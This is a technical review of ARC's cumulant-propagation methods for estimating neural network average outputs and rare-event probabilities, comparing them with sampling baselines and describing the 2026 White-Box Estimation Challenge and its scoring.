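Theorem 5.2 needs the extra condition because factorising does not help below order 3. Between $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-1}$ and $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2}$, the user needs covariance propagation. Its advantage over Monte Carlo sampling in this range is a factor between 1 and $n$, and reaches $n$ only at $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2}$. At width 256, that is the accuracy of about 65,000 samples.

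### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not cover the ReLU, which most of the published experiments use, because it is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe that the results extend to activation functions in general, under mild conditions. To show this, they would have to prove that the terms left out of the Hermite sums are together no larger than expected, and that small errors in a neuron's mean and variance cause only small errors in its Hermite coefficients. Both are easy to prove for polynomials, which have only finitely many Hermite terms. The ReLU's second coefficient, $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)/\sigma$, can become arbitrarily large as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so a proof would have to show that neurons with such large coefficients are rare enough not to matter.

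The theorems also omit constant factors, which can be large. Going by the leading terms of their published FLOP counts, the basic third-order algorithm takes $\tfrac73 n^4L$ FLOPs and the factorised one takes $30n^3L^2$, so factorising reduces the count by a factor of $7n/(90L)$ rather than $n$. At width 256, this factor is 5 with four hidden layers, and the saving disappears somewhere between 20 and 30 layers. ARC acknowledges that the theory provides no guarantee at any particular width.

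The theorems also do not apply when the width is fixed and the tolerance goes to zero. This would require higher and higher orders, and the proof works only if $K$ stays below some constant. The method itself may also be limited, because for functions like the ReLU, Wu and colleagues do not expect the sums over Hermite coefficients to converge at a fixed width. They instead expect a fixed number of terms to become accurate as the width grows. At fixed width, adding more terms could eventually make the estimate worse. Sampling, by contrast, can reach any tolerance on any network with enough samples.

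### The conjecture about depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalised MSE is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. They base this on a heuristic analysis of the error, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow $L^K$ at large depth. The cost is at most a constant times $Ln^{K+1}$ for the basic version and $L^2n^K$ for the factorised version with $K\ge3$.

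If the error really is as large as this bound, we can work out how the lead over sampling depends on depth. Sampling needs about $(n/L)^K$ forward passes to match the error, each costing about $Ln^2$. Dividing by the cost of the algorithm gives a lead of

$$\frac{n}{L^K} \;\text{ for the basic version and }\; \frac{n^2}{L^{K+1}} \;\text{ for the factorised one,}$$

up to constants. Doubling the depth cuts the factorised lead by a factor of 16 at third order and 32 at fourth order, whatever the constants are. With the constants set to one, a network of width 256 loses the whole lead at 16 layers for $K=3$ and at about 9 layers for $K=4$.

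By the same formulas, if the width $n$ is fixed and the depth $L$ is at least two, $L^K$ eventually exceeds $n$ as the order $K$ increases. The basic version then does worse than sampling even if $c_K$ never grows, and the factorised version does too at a somewhat higher order.

If depth grows in proportion to width, $L/n$ is constant, so the conjectured bound does not shrink as the network gets larger. Whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling in this case is an open problem. The error of sampling does not increase with depth, and Wu and colleagues believe that a sample-free algorithm can have the same property, but they have not found one.

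## Measured error per FLOP on random networks

The theorems cover polynomial activation functions and give no guarantee at any particular width, so we need experiments to show whether cumulant propagation beats sampling on a ReLU network of ordinary size. Wu and colleagues ran orders $K = 1$ to 4 on the ReLU networks described earlier, with widths up to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. At each order they tested up to four versions: basic, augmented, factorised, and factorised with augmentation. They used five random, untrained networks per setting with Gaussian inputs, and scored only the average output. Two side experiments, on rare outputs and on training, have a different target. ARC also wrote the algorithms, the sampling baseline and the extended FLOP counter, so outside checks matter, and the contest has since supplied a few.

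### Reading error against FLOPs

The main plots show variance-normalised MSE against FLOPs on log-log axes. Each point is one version of the algorithm at one order. Sampling gives a straight line that falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in FLOPs, because averaging $N$ samples gives a normalised MSE of $1/N$.

Suppose an estimator uses as much compute as $c$ forward passes and has a normalised MSE of $e$. Sampling with the same compute has a normalised MSE of $1/c$, which is $1/(ce)$ times the estimator's. To match the estimator's MSE, sampling needs $1/e$ forward passes, which is $1/(ce)$ times the estimator's compute. The gain is therefore the same whether it is measured in MSE at equal compute or in compute at equal MSE. For example, an estimator with $c = 1{,}000$ and $e = 10^{-5}$ has a gain of 100. ARC reports its best result at four hidden layers as a compute gain, reaching the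 same MSE as sampling with fewer than a hundredth of the FLOPs. Because MSE is a squared error, a gain of 100 makes the typical error only 10 times smaller.

The gap in MSE equals the gap in compute only because the MSE of plain sampling falls exactly as $1/N$. Against a sampler whose MSE fell as $1/N^2$, a hundredfold gap in MSE would correspond to a tenfold gap in compute.

The published FLOP formulas determine each point's position on the horizontal axis. For width 256 and four hidden layers, the two largest terms of each formula give the following approximate compute, in forward passes.

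| Order $K$ | Basic | Augmented | Factorised | Factorised and augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 730 | 1,200 | – | – |
| 3 | 87,000 | 88,000 | 16,000 | 57,000 |
| 4 | 14 million | 89 million | 3.2 million | 34 million |

Mean propagation and the last entry in the table differ by a little over seven orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues report that their best algorithms beat sampling on these networks at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

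### Budgets between two points

Sampling can use any compute budget, whereas cumulant propagation can use only a few fixed amounts. A budget of 15,000 forward passes is slightly too small for third-order propagation on the network above. Covariance propagation uses the equivalent of only 730 passes, while sampling uses all 15,000, so covariance propagation's lead over sampling is about 20 times smaller than it is at 730 passes.

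The spare compute can go into a blend. Take $w$ times the heuristic estimate plus $1-w$ times the average of $N$ samples. On any given network the sampling error averages to zero whatever the heuristic's bias, so the cross term vanishes and the normalised MSE is

$$w^2 e + \frac{(1-w)^2}{N}.$$

The blend's error is smallest when $w = \dfrac{1/e}{1/e + N}$, where it equals $\dfrac{1}{1/e + N}$. The blend is then as accurate as $1/e + N$ samples. For example, if the heuristic estimate is as accurate as 20,000 samples, blending it with 10,000 real samples gives the accuracy of 30,000. A heuristic estimator that beats sampling at equal compute therefore also yields a blend that beats sampling at every larger compute budget, although the ratio of their errors approaches 1 as the budget grows. Choosing $w$ requires knowing $e$, the average error for networks of that kind.

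*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a contest write-up, tested such a blend on networks of width 1,024, with a weight of 0.75 on covariance propagation and 0.25 on an improved form of sampling. It reports a score 24.85% below its baseline. If the baseline is covariance propagation alone, this is very close to the 25% reduction the formula predicts. A weight of 0.75 is best when sampling has three times the MSE of covariance propagation, and the blend's MSE is then three quarters of covariance propagation's.

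### The gains at width 256

Every order is exact with one hidden layer, so the comparison starts at two. Wu and colleagues found that the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to lose to sampling once $K$ reached 4.

The drop fits the conjecture about depth, under which each doubling of depth divides the factorised lead by 16 at third order and 32 at fourth order. A lead of 1,000 at two layers would then fall to about 60 and 30 at four layers, both within the measured range. At eight layers it would be about 4 at third order and 1 at fourth order, and the measured results change from a tie to a loss at about that depth.

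Under the conjecture, the lead also grows with width as $n^2$. An eight-layer network would need to be $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times wider, or about 1,450 neurons per layer, to match the fourth-order lead at four layers and width 256. Wu and colleagues also expect a wider network to reverse the loss, but they did not test one. These gains are all in FLOPs. In seconds, only the lead at two hidden layers is clear.

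The largest gains over sampling are close to the limit of what the ground truth can measure. At two hidden layers, fourth-order factorised and augmented propagation uses as much compute as about 26 million forward passes, by the same FLOP formulas. The ground truth comes from about 17 billion samples, so its noise caps the measured gain for this method at about 660, however small the true error is. The plain factorised version uses only about 1.6 million passes' worth of compute, so a gain of 1,000 can be measured.

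### Width

Wu and colleagues tested the predicted error of order $n^{-K}$ by plotting the error of the basic version against width for networks with four hidden layers. At large width, the error closely follows $n^{-K}$ at every order. Doubling the width divides the MSE by 2 for mean propagation, 4 for covariance propagation, 8 at third order and 16 at fourth order, while the normalised error of sampling stays the same.

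This is the most direct evidence that the polynomial result carries over to the ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. The check is only by eye, because the reference lines are drawn with the predicted slope through the last measured point, at width 256, and Wu and colleagues did not fit the slope separately. The plot does not rule out a different trend at larger widths, although the theory gives no reason to expect one.

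At small width the algorithms do badly, especially on deep networks, and raising $K$ can increase the error. The plots omit some points because their normalised MSE exceeds 10, which is more than ten times the MSE of a single sample. These estimates are also worse than always answering zero, which in the wide limit has a normalised MSE of at most about 8.7 across the depths tested, reached at 12 hidden layers.

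The conjectured bound $c_K(L/n)^K$ gives a reason why a higher order can increase the error. When the depth exceeds the width, $L/n$ is greater than 1 and each extra order makes the bound larger. If the constants $c_K$ grow with $K$, this also happens at somewhat larger widths. The method expands around a Gaussian distribution, and a neuron that sums only eight or sixteen terms need not be close to Gaussian.

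A contest result suggests that this comes from the expansion itself as well as from errors that build up through the layers. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant amalgonim supplied accurate cumulants, like those from very large samples, and used the expansion only to compute the final averages. The error fell up to order 4 and then rose. A series that behaves this way is called asymptotic.

### Depth

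Wu and colleagues measured the effect of depth by holding the width at 256 and increasing the number of hidden layers, $L$, to 12. For the deeper networks, the normalised error of the basic version at order $K$ grows roughly as $L^K$, as they had conjectured, so doubling the depth multiplies the third-order error by about 8 and the fourth-order error by about 16. ARC says in its contest announcement that its methods "break down as the depth grows".

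The contest graded covariance propagation on networks of three shapes, which allows a wider test. The normalised errors at width 256 are given above. For width 1,024 and 16 layers, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports a raw MSE of $3.93 \times 10^{-6}$ for the program the organisers provide. The infinite-width rule gives a variance of about 0.07 for one pass on those networks, so the normalised MSE is about $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

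| Width | Hidden layers | $L/n$ | Normalised MSE | MSE divided by $(L/n)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.23 |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.21 |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.13 |

If the conjectured bound is the actual size of the error, the last column should be constant. It varies by a factor of less than 2 across the three shapes, while the error varies by a factor of nearly 40. The ratio of depth to width therefore seems to determine the error of covariance propagation fairly well, even at 32 layers, a depth ARC did not test.

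Third-order propagation looks worse at large depth. jamesrahenry summarises tests of ARC's third-order code by the contestant hyojun_kwon, who wrote *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*. The error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and then 32. The conjecture predicts at most a factor of 8 per doubling once the error tracks the bound, and the last doubling exceeds that. The conjecture could still hold, because $c_3$ is unknown and the error may lie below the bound, but extrapolating the $L^3$ trend from 12 layers to 32 would underestimate the error.

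The same tests give third-order propagation a "gain" of 46 at depth 4 that falls to 1.3 at depth 32. The summary does not name the baseline, which is probably covariance propagation and can hardly be sampling at matched compute. By the published formulas, factorised third-order propagation uses as much compute as about 125,000 forward passes at 32 layers. Covariance propagation is only as accurate as about 480 samples on those networks. The survey reports that another contestant matched the third-order method's accuracy by multiplying the covariance-propagation estimate by 0.992, which reduced its MSE about threefold. Third-order propagation is therefore as accurate as perhaps 600 to 1,500 samples, and sampling at matched compute would have an MSE around 100 times lower.

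hyojun_kwon could not run fourth order on deep networks at all. It used up 61.5 GB of memory at 16 layers, and at 32 layers 122 GB was not enough.

### Removing the corrections

In an ablation, Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements without the two corrections described earlier, power cumulants and the full trace. At every order, the error no longer fell as width increased. At width 256, the ablated version was much worse than the full one and no longer competitive with sampling.

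Without the trace, mean propagation assumes that every neuron has variance 1 before the ReLU. But with weights drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 2/n)$, the variance in the first hidden layer is about 2. The algorithm therefore estimates each neuron's average after the ReLU as $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, when the true value is about $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 0.564.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can follow this error to the output. The last matrix adds up $n$ errors of 0.165, each multiplied by an independent weight of variance $2/n$, so the MSE is

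$$n \times \frac{2}{n} \times 0.165^2 \approx 0.055.$$

Dividing the ablated estimate's MSE by the variance of one pass, 1.36, gives a normalised MSE of 0.04. The ablated estimate is therefore as accurate as the mean of 25 samples, whether the width is 256 or one million, because the width cancels. The full version of mean propagation is exact on the same network.

Ablated covariance propagation has a smaller error of the same kind. Each variance at the first ReLU is off by 27%, an error that power cumulants remove.

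The ablation removed both corrections together, so the plots do not separate their effects. At even orders the algorithm does not use the trace, so the failure there must come from the missing power cumulants. At $K = 1$ the failure must come from the missing trace, because power cumulants make no difference to an algorithm that tracks only means. The ablation also indicates that someone who implements cumulant propagation from the general idea alone will probably get an estimator that does worse than sampling on wide networks.

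### Other activation functions

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two smooth activation functions, on networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, is a popular alternative to the ReLU that rounds off its corner. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, differs more from the ReLU because its output lies between $-1$ and 1.

The tanh networks needed bias terms because without them every output would average exactly zero over Gaussian inputs, leaving nothing to estimate. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, a tanh network without biases turns the input $-x$ into minus the output for $x$, and Gaussian inputs are as likely to be $x$ as $-x$. The algorithm handles biases simply by adding each one to the estimated mean of its neuron. After the first layer, Wu and colleagues drew the weights with variance $2.025/n$ and the biases with variance 0.111. With these values a neuron's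 input keeps a variance of 0.85 from layer to layer, and small differences between two inputs neither grow nor shrink on average.

The algorithm needs averages of powers of the activation function multiplied by polynomials, and neither function has formulas for these as simple as the ReLU's. Wu and colleagues instead used Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces the average over a Gaussian with a weighted sum over fixed points. They used 100 points. They concede that evaluating a function at chosen points is arguably not "sample-free" and hence not mechanistic, and they leave the question for later. The quadrature applies only to functions of one variable, so the algorithm still never runs the network.

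The paper describes the results for both functions as qualitatively similar to those for the ReLU. The advantage over sampling therefore does not depend on features specific to the ReLU, such as its closed-form averages or single kink. The tests still use the same width, the same Gaussian inputs, and random weights with carefully chosen scales.

### Better sampling baselines

Plain sampling is the weakest sampler anyone would seriously use, so Wu and colleagues also ran quasi-Monte Carlo, using scrambled Sobol sequences from the Python library SciPy. A Sobol sequence spreads its points over a cube more evenly than independent draws do, and scrambling randomises the points while keeping them evenly spread. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by a factor of around 1 to 10.

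At two hidden layers, cumulant propagation still leads quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of at least about 100. At four layers the lead is smaller. It would vanish if cumulant propagation were only 10 times better than plain sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo were also 10 times better than plain sampling, although these two extremes need not occur at the same budget.

Contestants have since tried other improvements. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* starts with antithetic sampling, which runs the network on both $x$ and $-x$ for each random input. In the first hidden layer the pair of outputs adds up to

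$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|.$$

For a neuron with variance 1 before the ReLU, the average of the pair has variance $\tfrac14(1 - 2/\pi) \approx 0.091$, compared with 0.170 for two independent draws. The benefit weakens in later layers. The write-up then adds whitening, a linear transformation of the inputs that makes their sample covariance exactly the identity matrix. This takes very little compute compared with the forward passes. The mean and covariance of the inputs then match the Gaussian's exactly, as the initial mean and covariance in covariance propagation do.

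On 32-layer networks with 5,000 samples, the write-up reports an MSE of $1.17 \times 10^{-5}$ for plain sampling. Antithetic pairs lower it to $8.81 \times 10^{-6}$, and adding whitening lowers it to $4.18 \times 10^{-6}$, a total reduction by a factor of 2.8.

jamesrahenry's survey also includes measurements from amalgonim, who found a gain of at most 1.05 from antithetic pairs, 1.05 from whitening and 1.73 from a randomly shifted lattice (a regular grid of points moved as a whole). Whitening helps less when added to a lattice, because the lattice already balances the inputs. Even skye_nygaard's fixed set of inputs, which did 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference, is within the range that Wu and colleagues found for quasi-Monte Carlo. So far, improved sampling has gained less than a factor of ten on these networks. That is too little to overtake cumulant propagation on shallow,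 wide networks, but it increases sampling's lead on deep ones.

### A wider network

The most important prediction is that the lead over sampling grows with width, but ARC's experiments stop at width 256. The best test so far comes from 504aldo, a solo contestant who built a factorised third-order estimator for networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers. By Wu and colleagues' formulas, their third-order algorithm would take about 3.7 times the contest's compute budget at that size. 504aldo reduced the computation by rearranging the products and compressing the contributions from early layers, and added an approximation to the fourth-order terms that takes little compute.

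The raw MSE was $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$. Dividing by the variance of about 0.07 gives a normalised MSE of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which plain sampling would need about 3.3 million samples to match. The version that uses ordinary matrix multiplication used about $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, or 24,000 forward passes, so plain sampling needs about 140 times as many FLOPs for the same error. A later version with faster matrix multiplication raises this factor to about 200, matching the figure 504aldo quotes, but a sampler could use the faster method too.

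Four times the width thus gives a large lead at a depth where width 256 would give none. The error is credible because AIcrowd's server ran the program and compared the answers with AIcrowd's own ground truth. The estimator is only partly independent of ARC's work, because 504aldo took the order-three method and the coefficients of its terms from ARC's paper and reference code. 504aldo then had a language model write the program and fitted a few constants on eight public networks from the same random distribution.

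## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The experiments above estimate averages of ordinary size, but ARC's safety plan requires estimating the probability that a model does something it almost never does, which is harder. As with the catastrophe detector, this probability $p$ is the average of a function that returns 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so plain sampling estimates it as the fraction of $N$ runs in which the event happens. When $p$ is small, mean squared error is a misleading score for this estimate.

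### Why answering zero can beat sampling

A single run returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is almost exactly $p$ when $p$ is small. Sampling therefore has an MSE of about $p/N$. An estimator that ignores the network and always answers zero is off by $p$, so its MSE is $p^2$. Zero has the smaller error whenever

$$p^2 < \frac{p}{N}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{1}{N}.$$

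When $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 10{,}000$, sampling finds no examples of the event 99 times out of 100 and returns zero. Otherwise, it almost always finds one example and returns $10^{-4}$, which is 100 times the true probability. These overestimates produce nearly all of the MSE. The table compares sampling with always answering zero and with an estimate that is 30% too high.

| Estimate of $p = 10^{-6}$ | MSE | Variance-normalised MSE | Relative error |
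|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 runs | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 1,000% |
| Always zero | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 100% |
| 30% too high | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ | 30% |

When $p$ is about $10^{-6}$, an estimate of zero looks as accurate on the variance-normalised scale as Monte Carlo with a million samples, even though it doesn't distinguish that probability from $10^{-20}$.

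The last column is the *relative error*, the root mean squared error divided by $p$. For sampling it is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, where $pN$ is the expected number of hits. One expected hit gives a relative error of 100%, the same as answering zero, and getting down to 30% takes about 11. Relative error also has a flaw, because it is capped at 100% for underestimates but unbounded for overestimates.

### The threshold experiment

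Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events by changing the last activation function of their random networks. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, with ReLUs in the first three. Each neuron in the fourth layer outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3.

With this one threshold, the probabilities vary widely between neurons. By the infinite-width rule used earlier, the input to a threshold neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.89 over random network inputs, and its mean varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the neuron's input were exactly Gaussian, it would exceed 3 with probability $4 \times 10^{-4}$ when its mean is 0, and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ when its mean is $-2.2$. Wu and colleagues grouped the probabilities into seven buckets, each spanning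 a factor of 10, so that the largest ones would not dominate the average. Within each bucket, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability. They used 205 random seeds in total.

They ran the factorised algorithm at order $K = 3$ against sampling with $N = 5{,}695$, which takes a similar number of FLOPs. (The published formulas give about 16,000 passes for the same algorithm with four ReLU layers. The difference is presumably because a network that ends at the threshold needs less work in its last layer.)

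At probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ (about $2 \times 10^{-6}$), the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Sampling would produce an average of only 0.01 hits there, giving a relative error of around 1,000%, and would need about 1,100 times as many samples to reach 30%. For the mean output of a four-layer network, the algorithm's advantage was only a factor of 10 to 100. The algorithm beat every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$ (about $2 \times 10^{-8}$).

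### The other baselines

Two of the baselines use the same samples more cleverly. Instead of counting how often a neuron's input exceeds 3, the first estimates the mean and variance of the input from the samples and returns the probability that a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3. Every sample contributes to this estimate, even if none reaches the threshold. The second baseline also estimates the third cumulant, $\kappa_3$, and uses it to correct the Gaussian answer. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the input and $t = (3-\mu)/\sigma$, the Hermite formulas give

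$$\Pr[z > 3] \approx 1 - \Phi(t) + \varphi(t)\,\frac{t^2-1}{6}\,\frac{\kappa_3}{\sigma^3}.$$

Cumulant propagation uses the same kind of formula, with an extra term from the fourth-order trace, but computes the cumulants from the weights.

For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant propagation did best, followed by sampling with the third cumulant, sampling with a Gaussian, answering zero, and plain sampling. Wu and colleagues found that the Gaussian method did about equally well whether its means and variances came from samples or from cumulant propagation, so most of the method's error must come from leaving out the higher cumulants.

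In the formula, these cumulants have a larger effect further into the tail. The ratio $\kappa_3/\sigma^3$ is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. A skewness of 0.02 changes the probability by about 9% if the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and by about 41% if it is five above. Skewness is also hard to estimate from samples. With 5,695 nearly Gaussian samples, the typical error is about $\sqrt{6/N} \approx 0.03$, which is enough to make the estimated probability at five standard deviations wrong by about two thirds.

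Cumulant propagation eventually fails because of the same effect. The relative size of the correction grows roughly as $t^3$, and some of the terms the algorithm drops grow faster. At sufficiently small probabilities, none of the methods did significantly better than estimating zero.

The baselines did not include importance sampling, which reweights samples from a skewed input distribution and can be extremely effective on rare events. For example, a Gaussian variable is more than five standard deviations above its mean with probability about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain sampling needs about 39 million samples to estimate this probability with a relative error of 30%. If we instead sample from a Gaussian centered at the threshold and weight each sample by the ratio of the original density to the new one, we need only 63. A good shift is harder to find in a deep network, so the gain would be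 smaller, but we would have to run the comparison to know by how much.

### Earlier work on language models

ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already compared importance sampling with methods that use a model's internals, on small trained transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. (Wu here is Gabriel Wu, while Wilson Wu led the 2026 paper. Jacob Hilton is an author of both.) The model reads a random string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. The task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular target token.

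Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each input token independently. For each distribution they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured with about 4.3 billion model runs. Each method could use roughly 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find a typical target even once.

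They tried two kinds of method:

- **Importance sampling.** One version keeps the input tokens independent but favours tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, which lets it exploit interactions between tokens.
- **Activation extrapolation.** A simple version fits a Gaussian-like curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the last matrix and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

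Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which depends only on $p/q$. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because many estimates were zero, they replaced each method's output $x$ with $ax^c + b$ before scoring, using fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. After this adjustment, plain sampling does about as well as the best constant answer. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

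| Layers | Best constant | Gaussian-like fit | QLD | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

QLD clearly beat plain sampling, and both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD. With many more samples, QLD improved but leveled off at a point still worse than importance sampling, so its remaining error is a bias from treating the two parts as independent.

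The budgets were less equal than they look because importance sampling needs new runs for each target token, whereas QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all of them. Estimating all 256 probabilities takes about 256 times as much compute with importance sampling. However, the importance samplers were fairly basic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in its blog post about the paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that more advanced samplers might have done better. It did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

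ARC's interest comes partly from cases where importance sampling cannot work. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. Yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling also adds little as a training tool, since training a model to lower the estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

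### What it means to beat plain sampling

Plain sampling is a reasonable baseline for estimating a network's mean output, because better samplers have so far improved on it by less than a factor of ten on random networks. It is a weak baseline for rare events. When an event's probability is below $1/N$, an estimator can beat plain sampling with $N$ samples by answering zero, and fitting a Gaussian to the same samples does better still. Wu and colleagues included both of these as baselines, so their result is much stronger than a win over plain sampling alone. But evidence from language models suggests that importance sampling is the harder baseline to beat. ARC argues that a mechanistic estimator should match any clever sampler, but that argument assumes the conjecture that such experiments are meant to test.

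### Newer results on trained models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reuse the same small models and target tokens. They object to the fitted adjustment because it uses the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The adjustment also affects the ranking, because importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and without the adjustment a single zero would have made its average Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

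Their own estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, a technique known as multilevel splitting:

1. Start with a population of activations from just before the last matrix, and a distribution fitted to such activations.
2. Score each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The model outputs the target when this score is above zero.
3. Set a bar partway up the current scores, discard the activations below it, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
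4. Move the copies by random steps that follow the fitted distribution but stay above the bar.
5. Repeat with a higher bar until it reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If a tenth of the population survives each round, nine rounds are enough to reach a probability of $10^{-9}$.

The new method had a lower squared error in log probability than QLD at all three model sizes. That loss treats overestimates and underestimates alike. QLD did better on the Itakura–Saito loss, because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes underestimates more. The ranking of the two methods can therefore depend on the loss. The new method also takes more compute than QLD, and its advantage is concentrated among the rarest tokens, where the ground truth is least reliable. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion runs give about four hits, so the ground truth has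 a relative error of about 48%.

Importance sampling has also worked on much larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request, so the randomness comes from the model's choice of words rather than from the input. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it instead chose words at random from its predicted distribution and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

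To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. They report matching the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. At that probability, their reference of 10,000 ordinary samples per request would contain only one harmful answer on average, so it is a weak check on any single estimate. The saving in FLOPs is smaller than the saving in samples, because reweighting requires computing the probability of each answer under both the original and the altered model.

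## An open contest with a fixed compute budget

In May 2026 ARC launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, an open contest that produced several of the results above. Contestants submit programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average activations within a fixed compute budget. AIcrowd runs the programs on its own test networks and ranks the results.

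"White-box" refers to the use of the weights, but ARC allowed any method, including plain sampling, because it wants whichever algorithm works best. It said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, as its own algorithms do on wide networks.

### Rounds, budgets and prizes

| Round (2026) | Width | Hidden layers | FLOP budget per network | Prizes (US dollars) |
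|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | none |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | 50,000 |
| Phase 2, 23 August to 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $2^{41} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 100,000 |

The budgets grew with the networks. A forward pass takes $2n^2L$ FLOPs if a multiply-add counts as two, so each budget allows about 65,000 passes. This agrees with AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which reports that the sampling behind the reference answers used about 15,000 times the Phase 1 budget. The reference answers use $10^9$ samples per network.

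In Phase 1, the three best scores earn $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and the best algorithmic contribution earns $10,000. Phase 2 doubles every prize. ARC awards the algorithmic prizes at its own discretion and will probably pick the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, so a sampling method could win the top score prize but have little chance at the algorithmic one.

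The public ranking is provisional. Each team designates one submission, and AIcrowd reruns it on networks that nobody has seen. The prizes for the best scores depend only on this rerun.

### How the score works

A program returns the average activation of every neuron in every hidden layer, but only the last layer counts. For each network, WhestBench multiplies the MSE by the share of the budget used, with a minimum of one tenth:

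$$\text{score} = \text{MSE} \times \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where $C$ is the compute used and $B$ is the budget. The final score is the average over all test networks, and lower is better. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, WhestBench replaces its answer with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1. This is a harsh penalty. At depth 32, an answer of zeros has an MSE of about 0.96, so one failure in 50 networks adds about 0.02 to an average that would otherwise be around $10^{-7}$. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant pranay212 deliberately used 56,000 of 65,536 available pairs of inputs, because the full set left no margin in the budget on hard networks and a version with about 62,000 ran into the time limit.

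For a pure sampler, the number of samples cancels out of the score. Suppose one forward pass costs $c$ FLOPs and its output has variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ samples the MSE is $\sigma^2/N$ and the compute is $cN$. As long as $cN$ is at least a tenth of the budget,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \times \frac{cN}{B} = \frac{\sigma^2 c}{B}.$$

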